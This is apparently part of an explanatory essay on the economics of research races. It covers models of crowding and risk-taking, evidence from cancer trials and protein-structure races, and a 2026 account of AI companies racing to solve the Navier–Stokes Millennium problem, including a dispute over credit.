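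| Value of the problem | Researchers in the race | Mean wait in the race | Researchers in the optimum | Mean wait in the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 49 | 2.0 years | 37 | 2.7 years |
| 40 | 19 | 5.3 years | 23 | 4.3 years |
| 10 | 1 | 100 years | 9 | 11 years |

Only the most valuable problem attracts too many researchers. The loss is just 3 percent of total value because the neglected problem is worth little. Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that the best allocation of researchers would produce at most about 20 percent more value than the race when problem values follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few problems are worth far more than the rest.

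A problem can also attract too many people because it is easy. Suppose two problems are equally valuable but one is ten times as hard, with a hazard rate of 0.001 for each researcher. Of 65 researchers, 55 choose the easy problem and 10 the hard one, although the best split would be 24 and 41. This mistake loses much more value, since the best split is worth 18 percent more than the race. Hopenhayn and Squintani therefore call a problem "hot" if it offers a high return on a researcher's time, whatever its importance. They also cite a 2020 model by Lee, in which a problem that is both more valuable and more difficult may attract too few researchers.

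### An unsolved problem can wait

So far a planner has had no reason to save a problem for later. There may be a reason if researchers can move on to another problem, because one that nobody solves this year is still there next year. Hopenhayn and Squintani illustrate this with two researchers, two periods and two problems, worth 3 and 1. In each period, one researcher alone on a problem has a 37.5 percent chance of solving it, and two together have a 50 percent chance.

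In the first period, the expected value to society is 1.5 whether both researchers work on the valuable problem or they split up. In the second period, both work on the best problem left. That period is worth 1.05 if they split up earlier and 1.00 if they didn't, because splitting up makes it more likely that the valuable problem is still available. A planner would therefore split them up.

Neither researcher wants to switch to the lesser problem. Switching would halve that researcher's expected reward in the first period, from 0.75 to 0.375, and raise it by only 0.03 in the second, because the rival gets half of the later benefit. In a field of hundreds, a researcher who switched would get almost none of that benefit. Researchers racing for credit therefore ignore the future value of a problem they leave unsolved, and the field solves its best problems too soon.

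Barzel's competitors also moved too early, because nobody owned the opportunity. Hopenhayn and Squintani show that if each open problem had an owner, the owner would hire the right number of researchers to work on it. Patents don't provide this kind of ownership, because they give rights over a solution and not over the problem.

### The cost of moving on

When somebody solves a problem, everyone who was working on it has to learn a new subject or buy new equipment. A researcher who joins a crowded problem makes it more likely that the others will soon have to do this, without compensating them.

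Suppose moving costs c per person and each researcher has a hazard rate of λ on any problem. A researcher on a problem worth z, with m people working on it, wins z at a rate of λ and has to move at a rate of λm. That is worth λ(z − mc) a year. Competition makes this equal on every problem, down to the least valuable one that anyone attempts, worth z₀, which has hardly anyone on it. So

m = (z − z₀)/c

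If moving costs 1 and z₀ is 10, a problem worth 60 attracts 50 researchers. When one of them solves it, all 50 move, at a total cost of 50, which leaves a net value of 10. A problem worth 30 attracts 20 researchers and also leaves 10. The field produces no more than if everyone worked on problems worth 10.

With a hazard rate of 0.01 and a discount rate of 5 percent, a planner would put only 12 people on the problem worth 60 and 6 on the one worth 30. The more valuable problem would then take more than eight years on average instead of two. The planner accepts the delay because the other researchers are solving other problems in the meantime. If new problems arrive steadily, a field eventually solves problems of each value as fast as they arrive, with or without a planner, but without one it spends more on moving researchers between problems and has fewer good problems open at any time.

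Lowering the cost of moving doesn't reduce the waste. If c falls to 0.5, the problem worth 60 attracts 100 people, who together again spend 50 on moving. The planner would assign 18 people to it and spend 9.

Hopenhayn and Squintani estimated the total loss using a spread of values from patent research. If moving costs 1 million per researcher, competition achieves about 28 percent of the value a planner could. As the cost approaches zero, the figure falls to about 17 percent. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. But if moving is completely free, the loss disappears, because everyone works on the best problem until somebody solves it and then goes on to the next, as the planner would want. An estimate that jumps from an 83 percent loss to none when a tiny cost becomes zero can't be a reliable measure of any real field. Still, the calculation makes it plausible that turnover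 wastes more than the uneven distribution of researchers does.

The model also assumes that solving one problem doesn't affect which problems appear next. In mathematics, solving a good problem often suggests more of them. If every solution led to another problem of equal value, there would be no reason to save good problems for later. Too many people would still work on the best ones, because newcomers would ignore the moving costs they impose on others.

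### Quick projects before valuable ones

*The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) finds two other reasons why competition can misdirect research. Firms race for easy projects that are worth less, and they also choose difficult projects where they can keep a larger share of the value. The model assumes that researchers can switch projects freely and don't duplicate one another's work. The best plan in this model is for everyone to work together on one project at a time, so crowding is harmful only if the project is the wrong one.

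Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, added free entry to this kind of model to study Covid-19 research. In their example, a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug for the same disease is worth 6, but whichever comes second is worth half as much. The two together are therefore worth 13 if the vaccine comes first and 11 if the drug does. Firms receive the full social value of what they invent.

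To see how the number of firms matters, suppose each firm has a hazard rate of 0.1 a year on the vaccine and 0.2 on the drug, and the discount rate is 5 percent. Once either is invented, every firm works on the other. If two firms both start with the vaccine, each has an expected payoff of 5.07. If one switched to the drug, its expected payoff would fall to 4.95, so neither switches.

With three firms, each has an expected payoff of 3.65 if they all start with the vaccine, but a firm that switched to the drug would expect 3.71. A second firm then does better by switching too, and so does the third, which leaves all three working on the drug with an expected payoff of only 3.16 each. Inventing the drug before the vaccine reduces the vaccine's value, but each firm bears only a third of that loss.

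Now suppose entry costs 4. Only two firms enter, because a third would expect to earn just 3.16, and both work on the vaccine. If the disease spreads and both products become worth 50 percent more, a third firm would expect to earn 4.75, so it enters, and all three firms start with the drug. After entry costs, society's expected gain rises from 2.1 to 2.2. It would have risen to 7.2 if the original two firms had kept working on the vaccine.

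A uniform increase in rewards doesn't change the direction of research if the number of firms is fixed, but with free entry it can push firms towards quick projects. Bryan and colleagues prove that if the increase is large enough, there is no equilibrium in which all the firms work on the more valuable project. Such an increase also brings in too many firms.

In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model the pool of researchers is fixed, so without moving costs a uniform increase in rewards again changes nothing. With moving costs, the increase does harm even though no new researchers enter. Suppose a funder doubles every reward while the solutions' value to society stays the same. The problem worth 60 then attracts 100 researchers instead of 50, and they spend 100 on moving, which is more than the solution is worth. Neither model supports raising all rewards to draw researchers to neglected problems.

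The models have different implications for a famous problem, although in both its appeal depends on the prize divided by the difficulty, or V/d in the terms used for scientific races. If the problem has become approachable while its fame has stayed the same, it is hot, and Hopenhayn and Squintani would expect too many people to work on it. If it is still very hard, Bryan and colleagues would expect researchers to prefer quicker results, even if these reduce what a full solution would add. The same conjecture could therefore attract too few people for decades and then too many within a year.

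### Paying more for the right problem

Since relative rewards determine the direction of research, a funder needs to change the rewards for some problems and not others. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidising less profitable lines of research, as governments already do for drugs against rare diseases. Tax breaks for all research don't help, because they leave the choice of problem to the competitors. Prizes and career pressures in universities may worsen the crowding by drawing researchers to a few high-profile breakthroughs.

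Bryan and colleagues recommend subsidies for difficult, valuable projects and joint ventures between rivals. In the three-firm example, paying 12 percent more for the vaccine, whenever it arrives, would bring all three firms back to it as long as no fourth entered. But the funder would have to set this bonus while every firm was working on the drug and nobody was producing evidence about the vaccine.

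Bryan and Lemus think the main difficulty for policy is that, to correct the direction of research, a funder must know about inventions that firms could have made but didn't. Patents and ordinary prizes reward only what somebody has invented, so they may not correct the direction even if they produce the right total amount of research. In an earlier abstract of their paper, reproduced by Marginal Revolution (2017), Bryan and Lemus warned that such policies might even be worse than none. The difficulty is smaller in mathematics than in industry because lists of open problems show what nobody has solved. But a funder would also need to know how hard each problem is, which the lists don't show.

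All of this assumes that winners receive the full value of their solutions. They usually capture much less, so there is probably too little research overall, even after allowing for races, as Bryan and Williams (2021) explain in *Innovation*. A particular problem can still attract too many researchers, and this does more harm when research is already scarce, because even fewer people are left to work on neglected problems.

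### Higher stakes and bigger risks

In these models, the prize goes to whoever is first. Committees that hire researchers or choose papers for a leading journal often want the most impressive result instead, and this changes which problems are attractive. Gross and Bergstrom designed their model for contests judged this way, and in it riskier projects are more valuable if they succeed.

They first consider contests that nobody can decline, such as competition for academic jobs. If everyone chose equally risky projects, one researcher could choose a slightly riskier one and, with almost no extra risk of failure, beat every rival who succeeded. In a large group with half as many jobs as candidates, candidates keep choosing riskier projects until everyone's project has a 50 percent chance of success. There are then just enough successes to fill the jobs, so nobody needs to do better than the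 others who succeed. Even mild competition has a strong effect in small groups. If four people compete for three jobs, most of them choose projects with less than a 75 percent chance of success.

When researchers can decline to compete, higher stakes draw in more of them and make each competitor's project riskier, as in the earlier example of the elite journal. These effects cancel out in the number of elite results. With room for papers from a quarter of the field, 25 out of 100 researchers produce an elite result whether the premium is 1, 2 or 3, while the number who produce an ordinary result falls from 50 to 25 and then to none. Raising the premium from 1 to 2 in effect gives up 25 ordinary results to make the 25 elite ones more valuable. Society gains only if the riskier projects improve each elite result by more than an ordinary result is worth. Otherwise, too many researchers work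 on glamorous problems and ordinary work suffers.

Higher stakes thus lead to harder projects in this model, because judges compare everyone's results at the end and an exceptional result has the advantage. They lead to easier projects in Bryan and colleagues' model, where the first invention takes the prize and speed matters more. A young mathematician may face both kinds of competition. A hiring committee will compare her with people working on other problems, but under the priority rule, her credit for solving her own problem depends on being first.

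Collaborators can also disagree about risk. Gross and Bergstrom compare a postdoctoral researcher who is one of ten people competing for three jobs with an assistant professor who is one of ten competing for nine promotions. The postdoctoral researcher has reason to attempt risky projects that the professor would never choose, even though the two may be coauthors.

Researchers have less incentive to take risks if judges can't reliably tell which results are better. If judges can only tell success from failure, researchers do best to choose the safest project available. Solving a famous problem is one of the few risky projects whose value researchers can count on judges to recognise.

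## 2015 to 2025: What has been measured

The models predict that competitors will neglect slow projects, but this is hard to check because a project that nobody starts leaves no record. In cancer research, however, it is possible to list potential projects, including those nobody has started. Doctors classify cancers by organ and by how far they have spread, and each class is a group of patients for whom somebody could test a drug. How long a test takes depends largely on how long those patients live, because a company normally has to show that its drug extends their lives.

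In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) examined whether companies avoid research that takes a long time. They give the example of two prostate cancer trials that reported results in 2011. A company paid for a three-year trial of a drug for advanced cancer, which about 20 percent of men survive for five years. The National Cancer Institute, an American government agency, paid for an 18-year trial of a treatment for early-stage cancer, which about 80 percent of men survive for five years.

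### Fewer trials where results take longer

An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies almost always file before they begin trials. After a three-year trial, a company has 17 years left to sell the drug without competition, and after an 18-year trial it has two. Companies may also be more impatient than society, which would make ρ higher than r.

Society also benefits from quick projects, since patients are helped sooner, so Budish and colleagues compare how fast private and social returns fall as trials get longer. Suppose each year of a drug's use counts for 5 percent less than the year before, because of discounting and the risk that a better drug will replace it. The patent then covers 58 percent of the drug's useful life after a three-year trial, but only 10 percent after an 18-year trial. If the company discounts by a further 5 percent a year, those figures fall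 to 36 and 4 percent. A longer trial therefore makes a project less attractive to society, but the drop is much larger for the company.

To see whether companies behave this way, Budish and colleagues divided cancers into 201 groups by organ and stage, and counted the trials open to each group from 1973 to 2011. The registry lists nearly 12,000 trials for patients whose cancer has spread to distant organs, about 10 percent of whom survive for five years. It lists just over 6,000 for patients with localised cancer, about 70 percent of whom survive that long. Only about 500 trials tested ways to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients, or for the years of life they lost, didn't weaken the pattern.

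A shortage of good ideas for treating early cancers could also explain why they have fewer trials. Blood cancers help test this because regulators accept blood cell counts and similar measures as evidence that a leukaemia drug works, so a trial can end without waiting to see how long patients live. If a shortage of ideas were the cause, blood cancers with higher survival rates should also have had fewer trials, but they had more. Where patients die quickly, so that using these measures saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers. This is persuasive evidence that delay itself deters research, though it depends on a small number of blood cancers, which may differ from other cancers in ways the comparison misses.

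The smaller number of trials where patients survive longer doesn't prove that companies neglect slow research, because a planner acting for society would also do less of it. Budish and colleagues separated the trials by who paid for them. A 10-percentage-point rise in the survival rate was associated with 8.6 percent fewer publicly funded trials and about 13 percent fewer privately funded ones. Public money also paid for essentially all of the 120 or so trials known to have lasted more than 20 years. The funding data are the weakest part of this comparison, since they are missing for about half of the trials. Public agencies may also choose slow projects because companies avoid them, in which case the comparison would still be evidence of neglect but would misstate its size.

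The history of cancer-prevention drugs suggests the same thing. American regulators had approved six, and for each one, either public money paid for the main trials or regulators accepted an early sign of success, such as preventing infection with the virus that causes cervical cancer.

Budish and colleagues also estimated what the delays cost. Survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers between 1973 and 2003. If survival had improved as much for the others, Americans diagnosed in 2003 would have lived about 890,000 years longer in total. At $100,000 for each year of life, that is worth $89 billion, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. Quicker trials would have been valuable even if companies had chosen projects perfectly, so this figure doesn't measure how much companies' choices cost society.

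These results support Arrow's view that the market does too little research, and indicate that the shortage is worst where results are slow. A mathematician has no patent to expire, but a three-year contract may similarly discourage her from trying a conjecture that could take ten. Budish and colleagues deliberately left races out of their model, so we can't tell from their study whether too many companies are working on the late-stage cancers that attract the most trials.

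### Why a crowd does not prove over-supply

Trials for recurrent cancers outnumber prevention trials by more than 30 to one. In 2020, scientists from many fields switched to Covid-19 research within months. Either could be a case of too many researchers, but the number of people or projects isn't enough to tell.

A simple version of the memoryless race shows why. Suppose equally able researchers each have a hazard rate of λ, pay F to enter and give up no other work. They keep entering until the expected prize just covers the entry cost, while a planner would stop when one more researcher adds less than F to the value for society. The two numbers of researchers are

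equilibrium: n = V/F − r/λ

social optimum: n = √(Sr/(λF)) − r/λ

The number of researchers who enter grows roughly in proportion to the prize, but the right number grows only with the square root of the solution's value. Suppose λ is 0.01 a year, r is 5 percent and F is 1. If the prize is 10 and the solution is worth 20, five researchers enter, which is the right number. If an emergency then raises the prize to 100, the number who enter rises to 95. That is too many if the solution is now worth 200, because only about 27 should have entered. If the solution is worth 2,000, 95 is the right number, and if it is worth 20,000, more than 300 should have entered.

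Covid-19 plausibly raised the value of a solution far more than it raised the rewards for any one scientist, so there is a serious possibility that too few researchers worked on it, even though many did. They may also have worked on the wrong projects. In Bryan, Lemus and Marshall's example, a third firm's arrival leads all three to start with a quick drug instead of a more valuable vaccine. A measure of the influx would therefore need to separate quick projects from slow ones and account for the research that the newcomers gave up.

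Even in competitive fields, two teams may rarely finish the same race close together. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, looked for such races in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Of 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017, about 5 percent were in a race in which both teams finished before either made its result public. Only 5.6 percent of these races had three or more competitors. The count is a minimum because it misses teams that gave up earlier, but it suggests that most finished projects had no rival close behind.

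### What the runner-up gets

Races are hard to study because losers often abandon their work, and because two papers on the same subject may answer different questions. Structural biology avoids much of this difficulty. Each protein has a shape to find, and nearly all teams find it by growing crystals of the protein, firing X-rays at them and working out the shape from the resulting pattern.

Journals require scientists to upload each finished protein structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps the structure secret until the paper appears, or for at most a year. The upload dates therefore show when a team finished, even if the team never published. Hill and Stein count a team as *scooped* if a rival's structure of the same or a very similar protein became public after the team had uploaded its own. The team couldn't have copied its rival, and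 would probably have been first without it.

In one such race, groups in Irvine and Leiden worked on the same pair of linked proteins. The Leiden group collected its X-ray data seven months before Irvine did, but uploaded its structure in April 2013, a week after Irvine. Irvine's result became public in June and Leiden's in August. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in a specialist journal and received 39.

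Hill and Stein found 1,611 races like this. The table gives the winners' average results and how far the losers fell short of them. The citation figures cover races up to 2013, to allow five years for citations to accumulate.

| Outcome | Winners | Losers' shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Published the result | 88% | 2.6 percentage points |
| Appeared in one of the ten leading journals | 32% | 6.2 percentage points, or about a fifth |
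| Citations in five years | 28.8 | 21% |
| Among the most cited tenth of papers | 14.9% | 3.6 percentage points, or about a quarter |

The losers therefore received 44 percent of the citations that the two papers earned between them, although most models of races give them nothing.

The comparison would exaggerate the penalty if better teams tended to win. Winners were more likely to come from a top-50 university (28 percent, compared with 22 percent of losers). But when Hill and Stein used each team's record to predict its citations, the winners were predicted to get only about 6 percent more. Adjusting for the teams' characteristics also hardly changed the results, so luck seems to decide most of these close races.

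In theory, a consolation prize of this size greatly reduces racers' effort. In the two-racer example of Loury's model, with a prize of 10 and nothing for the loser, each racer chooses a hazard rate of 1.12 and spends 1.25. If the winner still gets 10 but the loser gets 7.9, in line with the measured citations, each chooses a rate of about 0.63 and spends about 0.4. If the consolation comes out of the original prize, so that the winner gets 5.6 and the loser 4.4, the rate falls to 0.49, close to the 0.47 a planner would choose. A race for credit may therefore cause much less excess effort than the patent-race models imply, at least when the number of racers is fixed.

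That calculation is probably too favourable, because the 44 percent applies to losers who had already finished. Someone halfway to a proof when a rival publishes may have nothing to publish. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their X-ray data but not yet uploaded a structure when a rival published. For these teams the citation gap was larger, at 28 percent, and even that figure covers only those that finished.

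Teams scooped early took 1.4 years longer between collecting their data and releasing the structure than teams scooped later, who had little left to change. Those scooped early were more likely to add other structures to the paper and to write about what the protein does as well as its shape. They also made more use of a method that starts from a similar known structure, which the winner may have just provided. Losing a race can therefore turn a duplicate project into a different one, so the loser's earlier spending isn't all wasted. Mathematicians racing to prove a conjecture may have fewer chances to do this, though one who loses can sometimes still publish a new method.

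Most of the penalty comes from the journal in which the losing paper appears. When Hill and Stein compared papers in the same journal, the losers had only about 4 percent fewer citations. Editors at the leading journals seem seldom to accept a paper when they know a rival has published first. Of the losing papers that did appear in *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, 90 percent were already under review when the rival's result came out. Losers whose results appeared within a month of the winner's received about as many citations as the winner, while those eight months behind received about half as many. Slower teams may have been weaker in other ways, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

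Dasgupta and Maskin justified giving the runner-up nothing by arguing that nobody can tell afterwards how close the runner-up came. The archive's dates solve much of this problem, and journals could use them to treat near-ties as ties. PLoS Biology already considers papers whose findings a rival has recently published first. A mathematician could get similar evidence by depositing a dated, sealed draft, as long as it contained a complete proof.

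Reputation also affects how the credit is divided. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65 percent of their combined citations, while a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 percent. Since the loser received the rest, winning raised either laboratory's share by 11 percentage points. Reputation therefore gives neither a stronger incentive to hurry once they are racing, but it makes entering less rewarding for the little-known one. This could discourage capable newcomers from racing against famous groups.

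Members of losing teams also received 20 percent fewer citations for their other work over the next five years than members of winning teams. The gap was 34 percent for people within seven years of their first publication and 16 percent for everyone else. Beginners on losing teams were also about 12 percent less likely to publish anything further in the life and medical sciences. The results after ten years are too imprecise to show whether the damage lasts.

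In mathematics the runner-up may get a smaller share of the credit than in experimental science, because a second proof adds less confirmation than a repeated experiment. Solving a famous problem also brings prizes and jobs, which are harder to divide than citations.

### Hurried work on important proteins

In the patent-race models, all solutions are equally good, so racing affects only how soon one arrives and how much it costs. But scientists can also decide how carefully to finish their work. Darwin complained that crediting whoever first named a species put "a premium on hasty and careless work". Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested a similar worry about protein structures.

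Their model has two equally able scientists who may have the same idea, and neither knows how far the other has got. A scientist first decides how much to invest in getting the project started. If it starts, she decides how long to work before publishing. Working longer improves the result but raises the risk that the other publishes first. She publishes when the proportional gain in quality from working a little longer just equals the loss from delay plus the expected loss of credit.

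To see how strong the effect could be, suppose quality after m years is 1 − e^(−m) of the best achievable, and the discount rate is 5 percent. A rival, if there is one, is equally likely to have started at any time between a year earlier and a year later. The table shows what each scientist would choose.

| Chance of a rival | Loser's credit, as a share of the winner's | Time spent | Quality reached |
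|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.0 years | 95% |
| 50% | Nothing | 1.3 years | 72% |
| 100% | Nothing | 0.7 years | 49% |
| 100% | 79% | 1.9 years | 86% |

The last row uses the citation penalty that Hill and Stein measured in *Scooped!*. In this example, sharing credit removes most but not all of the damage to quality.

The table omits a project's importance because importance raises the reward for careful and hurried work in the same proportion. It affects how much scientists hurry only by attracting rivals. Both scientists spend more on getting started when a project is important, so each is more likely to have a competitor and therefore finishes sooner. Hill and Stein prove from this that, if the scientists are otherwise the same, the most important projects are the most hurried and the worst executed.

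They tested this on 20,434 newly solved structures. They estimated how important each protein had looked beforehand by predicting how many citations its structure would receive, using facts scientists would have known at the time, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers had already discussed it. They measured quality by combining three standard scores, for how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the proposed shape fits the data and how many implausible angles it contains. The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so authors can't inflate them.

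Proteins at the 90th percentile of the importance ranking were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, an increase of 60 percent. Teams finished work on them more than two months sooner, and the quality of that work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Hill and Stein are more cautious about the speed result than the quality result because the time measure starts when a team collects its X-ray data, which leaves out the often longer work of growing crystals.

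Competition seems to cause at least part of the decline in quality among important proteins, although these proteins may also be harder to solve. Hill and Stein found that adjusting for the size of the molecule made little difference, but size is only one source of difficulty. Their better test uses structural genomics centres, which are government-funded laboratories whose job was to solve a wide range of structures. Only about 20 percent of these laboratories' structures ever appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of everyone else's, so they had much less reason to race. Quality fell less steeply with importance in these laboratories than elsewhere, whereas it should have fallen just as steeply if difficulty were the only cause.

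This is the best evidence so far that racing lowers quality. Its weakest assumption is that difficulty affects both kinds of laboratory equally. A centre that could choose among many proteins might have avoided the most troublesome important ones. It might also have had better equipment for difficult crystals.

Later teams usually made up for the poor quality by solving the same structure again, so most of the lasting harm is the cost of doing the work twice. A better structure normally requires a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein calculate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures that the race had made worse. That would pay for roughly 19,000 to 55,000 experiments, compared with about 150,000 structures in the archive. Allowing for uncertainty about the cost of each experiment widens the range to $1.5–8.8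 billion.

The estimate treats the structural genomics centres as a stand-in for a planner who cares about knowledge but not about who produces it. That is reasonable for quality, but the centres may have worked more slowly than society would want on a protein that mattered for a new drug. Racing makes the first version of a structure available sooner, and for some diseases having it two months earlier could be worth much more than $120,000. Whether the speed was worth the billions it cost depends on what people did with the early structures.

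Hurrying takes other forms in other fields. Hill and Stein mention a model by Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan in which competition leads scientists to study smaller samples, which makes their results less reliable. In mathematics, hurrying can produce a proof with a gap. A reader may be able to repair the gap without starting again, so the harm could be smaller than in structural biology, but an announced proof that turns out to be wrong can discourage others from working on the problem until the error is found.

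### Contests in the laboratory

Economists also run small contests in which they can set the prize, because no archive records how much effort scientists would have made in a different race. In a common design, each participant receives some money and can spend any part of it on a chance of winning a prize. The chance is proportional to the spending, so the formula for unequal racers applies. With a prize of 100, two participants should each spend 25, and four should each spend about 19.

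In contests where spending only decides who wins, participants often spend more than theory predicts, which adds to the waste it already predicts. If researchers behave the same way, the models underestimate how much effort a prize will attract. The extra effort would increase the loss on a problem that already has too many researchers, but it may be a benefit on a neglected one because it also brings the solution closer.

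Some causes of the excess may exist only in the laboratory. As in the experiments on entry, the stakes are small, and participants are often spending money that the experimenter has just given them. Researchers also have years to notice the mistake and stop. But the excess could be larger in real races, because they may attract mainly people who enjoy competing or overrate their chances, while a laboratory contest usually includes everyone who turned up.

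Scientists may put too much effort into races because they overestimate both the risk of being scooped and the penalty for it. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists what would happen to a project they had just submitted for publication. On average, the biologists put the chance of being scooped before it appeared at 27 percent, compared with about 3 percent estimated from the archive's records. They expected a scooped paper to have a 67 percent chance of publication, but 85 percent of scooped projects were published. They also expected it to receive 59 percent fewer citations than the winner's paper, nearly three times the measured penalty.

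Mistakes of this size could produce the behaviour seen in the laboratory. In the proportional contest, how much racers spend depends on the difference between the rewards for winning and losing. If the winner gets 100 and the loser 79, two rivals who know this will each spend about 5. If both believe that the loser gets only 41, each will spend about 15. They would appear to be spending about three times as much as they should, even though both are responding sensibly to their beliefs. Publishing the true figures would be a cheap way to reduce spending in such a race.

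Only 9 percent of the scientists Hill and Stein contacted answered the survey, and those who worry most about rivals may have been the most likely to reply. But the answers were still pessimistic when Hill and Stein compared them with the races that most closely matched the survey question.

In a separate survey for *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein came closer to a laboratory contest by varying the competition at random. Scientists from several fields considered projects described as more or less important or competitive. They expected more rivals on the important projects, and said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks on projects they believed were highly competitive. Because Hill and Stein assigned the descriptions at random, the difficulty of the projects can't explain the difference. Survey answers are weaker evidence than years of real work, but these came from scientists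 who compete in such races, and they agree with the archive data.

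## 2026: AI companies race for famous mathematics problems

Structural biologists race for months or years, and often learn of a rival only when the rival's result becomes public. In September 2026, rumours about a rival set off a race to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and the race ended in less than four days.

The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to moving fluids such as air and blood. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can *blow up*, meaning its speed grows without limit within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named this one of seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each. By 2026 mathematicians had solved only one of the seven.

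### From a rumour to a proof

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's own account of events. Since 28 August, OpenAI had been training a model that did far better at mathematics than its earlier ones. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all those still open. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman: "We were curious if ours could do it too."

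The system consisted of thousands of copies of the model, or *agents*, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others that it can blow up. OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that such a fluid can blow up even if no outside force acts on it.

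OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later shared each group's most useful ideas with the others. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first launch, a group of about 10,000 agents finished a proof that a fluid starting at rest can blow up under a smooth force. The official statement of the problem allows such a force. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

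Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) on all the problems, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model. At that price, the Navier–Stokes work would cost $6.5 million.

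### Who deserves the credit

OpenAI later realised that the rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. With help from several companies' models, they had proved that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. This result does not solve a Millennium problem.

By 22 August they had a computer-checked proof and planned to spend longer on a readable account. They hurried when they learned that OpenAI had heard of their progress. Buckmaster announced the results just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, and apologised that one of the three papers was "AI slop". Hill and Stein's model predicts this kind of haste, since a scientist who expects a rival to publish soon has less reason to keep improving her work.

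Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had pursued a research direction it learned about from the pair's work, and whether private material from their use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, could have contributed. Mills reports that Buckmaster also alleged that Bubeck pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic.

OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed their user data to solve the problem. It could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. It said that after finishing, it had offered them a joint announcement recognising their priority, because it believed they had solved Navier–Stokes too. OpenAI credits them with the Euler result under a smooth force and claims Navier–Stokes for itself.

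OpenAI's Euler proof used a very different method from the pair's, but its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because both teams relied on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to build a blow-up from an infinite series of smooth layers. By 2023 they had used it on a version of the Euler equations, but only with an irregular force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, called them the heroes of the story.

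News of the pair's progress helped OpenAI by prompting its effort, whether or not their mathematics also helped. In the models of Fudenberg and colleagues, a team gives up when it hears that its rival is far ahead. OpenAI instead started work, perhaps because the rumour suggested that famous problems had become easier than people had thought.

### The results that followed

On 6 October OpenAI released preprints on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 63 percent of the 372 are full solutions and another 27 percent settle special cases. They estimate the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 for each result it obtained.

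djbinder reports that on 20 November Alpöge used Anthropic's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. This is also a Millennium problem, but the Clay Institute has not yet awarded the $1 million prize. Its rules require a solution to be published and then allow mathematicians at least two years to accept it. The institute may also have to decide how much credit belongs to the person who used the model.

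### What changed for someone deciding whether to race

No company has explained its decisions using the race models, so applying them to 2026 requires interpretation. All four factors in a researcher's decision to enter a race seem to have changed: the prize, the difficulty, the entry cost and the opportunity cost.

OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the $1 million prize, and it spent more than that on the problem. Its main reward was probably public evidence of how capable its models are, and it presented the result that way. This reward is greater for more famous problems, so companies should be drawn to the most famous ones, whether or not they are the most useful.

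In the entry model of Bergstrom and colleagues, better tools don't change anyone's chance of winning or decision to enter if they multiply everyone's scientific capital equally and speed up ordinary work just as much. But the solution arrives sooner, so each extra racer saves society less time. In the harder version of the Stone Age symbols, a second racer was worthwhile if the solution was worth more than 45. If everyone became 20 times faster, Bob would still enter, but the threshold would rise to 265.

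The gains were not equal, however. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with a model that nobody outside the company could use. If we treat 88 hours as its average wait, its hazard rate was about 100 a year. A mathematician who would need 50 years on average has a rate of 0.02 a year and a one-in-5,000 chance of beating OpenAI. Even if she valued the prize at ten years of ordinary work, that chance would be worth less than a day of it. This comparison overstates the company's advantage, because it leaves out the problems on which the company failed. But a mathematician would still have to be hundreds of times faster for the race to look attractive.

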